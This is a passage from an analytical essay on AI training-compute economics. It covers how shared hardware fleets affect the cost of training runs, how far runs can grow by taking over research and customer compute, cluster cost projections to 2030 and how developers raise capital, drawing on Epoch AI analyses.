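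The published costs don't suggest that growth slowed because runs reached the forecasters' spending ceilings. Grok 4's $490 million is a seventh of the cost of the National Ignition Facility and about a fortieth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might spend. Even the hardware it ran on would have cost roughly $4.1 billion, a fifth of Carey's ceiling. Companies may have had much lower limits of their own, and some may have kept larger runs secret. But if the forecasters' ceilings never limited a run, better cost accounting can't explain why growth didn't stall when predicted.

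Developers sometimes chose smaller runs for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the training done after the main phase. New methods for teaching models to reason let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main phase. Applying those methods to a larger model would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for while competing with Anthropic. GPT-5's final run was therefore probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though reports projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

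### What only larger budgets explain

Sharing a fleet lowers the cost of a run once, while spending on compute has grown every year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a 92-fold increase in the annual rate of spending in a little over three years. Both figures are company totals, so the increase doesn't depend on how spending is divided among runs, experiments and customers. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year, and Epoch AI puts it at about $50 billion for 2026.

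Suppose a developer shared none of its hardware between projects in 2020 and all of it by 2025, cutting the cost of its runs twentyfold. The run size it could afford would have grown by an extra factor of 1.8 a year over those five years, with no further gain after that. Real developers had less to gain because some sharing predates 2020. DeepMind, for example, was already using AlphaGo Zero's hardware for other projects in 2017.

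The growth rates support the same conclusion. If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, cheaper computation accounts for only a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, over three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending.

Shared fleets may still have encouraged that spending, because investors are more willing to finance a cluster that can earn money from customers. This would raise the spending ceiling, not lower the price per operation. Customers did not provide most of the money at first, since OpenAI still relied on investors to pay for its research in 2025. Those investors were betting on future income, which the forecasters' ceilings left out.

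### Taking over the rest of the fleet

A developer whose final runs use only a small part of its compute can enlarge a run without buying more chips, by moving other chips to it. If final runs use a share *s* of research compute, moving the rest of that compute to them can enlarge them by a factor of at most 1/*s*. The limit is about 10 for OpenAI in 2024, 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax. Also moving the chips that served customers would have raised OpenAI's limit to about 15.

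OpenAI could reach the limit of 10 only by spending a whole year's research compute on final runs. GPT-4.5 probably trained for about four months and cost about $390 million. In an average four months of 2024, OpenAI spent about $1.7 billion on research compute, enough for a run a little over four times as large. With inference compute included, the run could have been about six times as large. These limits were higher by the end of the year because OpenAI's fleet grew. Even so, a developer that doesn't want a longer run has much less spare compute to draw on than the annual share suggests.

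The reserve also runs out quickly. If training runs grow fivefold a year on a fleet of constant size, a tenfold reserve lasts about 17 months and a fourfold reserve about 10. After that, runs can grow only as fast as the fleet.

Reallocation differs from cost sharing because a run that takes over other users' time also takes over their share of the cost. In the $1 billion cluster example, a run that displaced all 900 days of other research would be ten times as large and would cost $685 million instead of $68 million. The developer would spend the same total, because it was already paying for the experiments, but it would lose their results.

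Those results are hard to do without. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests that larger runs need more experiments beforehand, especially when the method is new. A developer could probably use most of its reserve on one model, but it would know less about how to train the next one. It would also have to stop generating some of the synthetic data that later models depend on.

Displacing customers is also expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggest that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. If the gap widens, developers will give up more income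 for every chip they move to training. A company short of cash can also do the reverse and move research chips to paying customers.

Epoch AI relies on this reserve in its analysis of lead times, the delays between planning an AI project and deploying the result. It expects each tenfold increase in a developer's compute to lengthen lead times by about a year, because large data centers, power plants and chip factories take years to build. Investors then wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before they finance the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of the fleet.

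If final training runs grow fivefold a year and the fleet grows 2.2-fold, the runs' share of compute would be 2.3 times as large after one year and 5.2 times as large after two. Starting from OpenAI's 2024 figure of about a tenth of research compute, that share would reach about a fifth after one year and about half after two. Runs could therefore outgrow the fleet at this rate for only about two years before displacing most experiments.

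So far, developers have had less need to raise a single run's share of their computing power than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026. If each dollar also buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI finds it has in recent years, OpenAI's computing power is growing about 4.5-fold a year. Runs that grow fivefold a year would then need their share of that power to rise by only about a tenth each year. The lead-times analysis is uncertain, since it gives the delay per tenfold increase as about a year in one place and eight months in another, and also calls four months plausible. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical for a data center of that size.

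### Clusters and runs in 2030

Projections to 2030 usually count the cost of buying the machines rather than the cost of each training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest future run from the full acquisition cost of its cluster, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. In its median projection, the cluster's cost rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Investment reaches only $30 billion in the conservative scenario, where progress disappoints, and $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario, where investors expect widespread automation. The median projection implies growth of about 2.3-fold a year, slower than the historical rate of about threefold that Epoch AI cites.

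A simple extrapolation gives a higher figure. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size developers used to train leading models in 2024, cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including its building and network. The 400,000 to 500,000 newer Nvidia chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35-fold a year. If that growth continues, the largest training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

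The next table shows a 100-day run's share of each cluster's cost, with that cost spread evenly over four years. The last column shows how much income other uses would have to bring in each year to cover the rest, excluding electricity, staff and interest.

| Projection | Cost of the cluster | Share charged to a 100-day run | Income needed from other uses, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative, 2030 | $30 billion | $2 billion | $7.5 billion |
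| Extrapolation, 2028 | $140 billion | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, median, 2030 | $200 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion |
| Extrapolation, 2030 | $770 billion | $53 billion | $193 billion |
| Epoch AI, aggressive, 2030 | $1 trillion | $68 billion | $250 billion |

Sharing clusters changes the third column but not the second. In an appendix, Epoch AI puts the best estimate of training hardware costs somewhere between the acquisition cost and the amortized cost, because some clusters will train several models. But the number of operations in its projected runs depends on how many chips the cluster has and how long they run, so a better estimate of each run's cost wouldn't make the runs larger.

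Electricity, rather than cost, was the limit that shaped Epoch AI's median. The first version had a cluster costing roughly $300 billion in 2030, but the team reduced it to $200 billion because the projected training runs together would have needed too much electricity. Even then, training would take about 50 gigawatts, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use worldwide. Sharing can't relieve a power shortage, although it does keep scarce power in use between runs.

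Sharing matters more for a $770 billion system, because the obstacle is money. A company might well pay $53 billion for a run if it expected the model to earn more. Other uses would then have to bring in $193 billion a year, almost three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If customers and experiments could justify only half of that $193 billion, the developer would have to find another $359 billion itself. The system is affordable only if demand for AI grows enormously by 2030, however its owner accounts for the training run.

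Longer runs would make sharing less valuable. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth their cost, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 on the current trend. A nine-month run uses 19% of a cluster's four-year life, so $1 billion covers a run about 5.3 times as large as it would if the money had to cover the whole cluster. For a 100-day run, the figure is 14.6 times. Once training times stop growing, training compute would grow only about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. More chips would require more capital at the start, which cost sharing doesn't reduce.

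### Raising the capital

Analysts disagree about whether developers can raise enough money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, of which $34.5 billion pays for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Carey set his ceiling for companies at about one year's research budget, but Anthropic secured hardware and buildings worth more than five times its annualized revenue when it announced the plan.

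Most of the TPU lenders wanted protection. Broadcom guarantees part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt, and the largest portion of that pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. On a loan repaid in equal installments over five years, the lower rate would reduce each payment by about 7%. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, 7% equals about three weeks of growth. Whether a borrower can get the loan at all affects the size of a run far more than the interest rate does.

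The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives of the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and concludes that total investment could approach $7 trillion. The two views partly concern different periods and borrowers, since Epoch AI studied one fast-growing developer backed by strong suppliers, while The Information described the whole industry over several years. Epoch AI also reports a sign of strain among the largest builders, as investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

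The supply of AI chips sets a further limit, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute can't grow faster than the world's stock indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once the two companies use most of that stock, quadrupling their compute each year would require worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise developers' compute would grow more slowly, though better chips and continued construction would keep it growing for years.

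A correction to the price of a run would be equivalent to more months of growth if runs grew more slowly. If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, a developer would need 21 months to double the size of its largest run and almost six years to increase it tenfold. Halving the cost of a run through sharing would therefore put a developer 21 months ahead of one that could not share, compared with 3.4 months on the trend that Lohn and Musser extrapolated.
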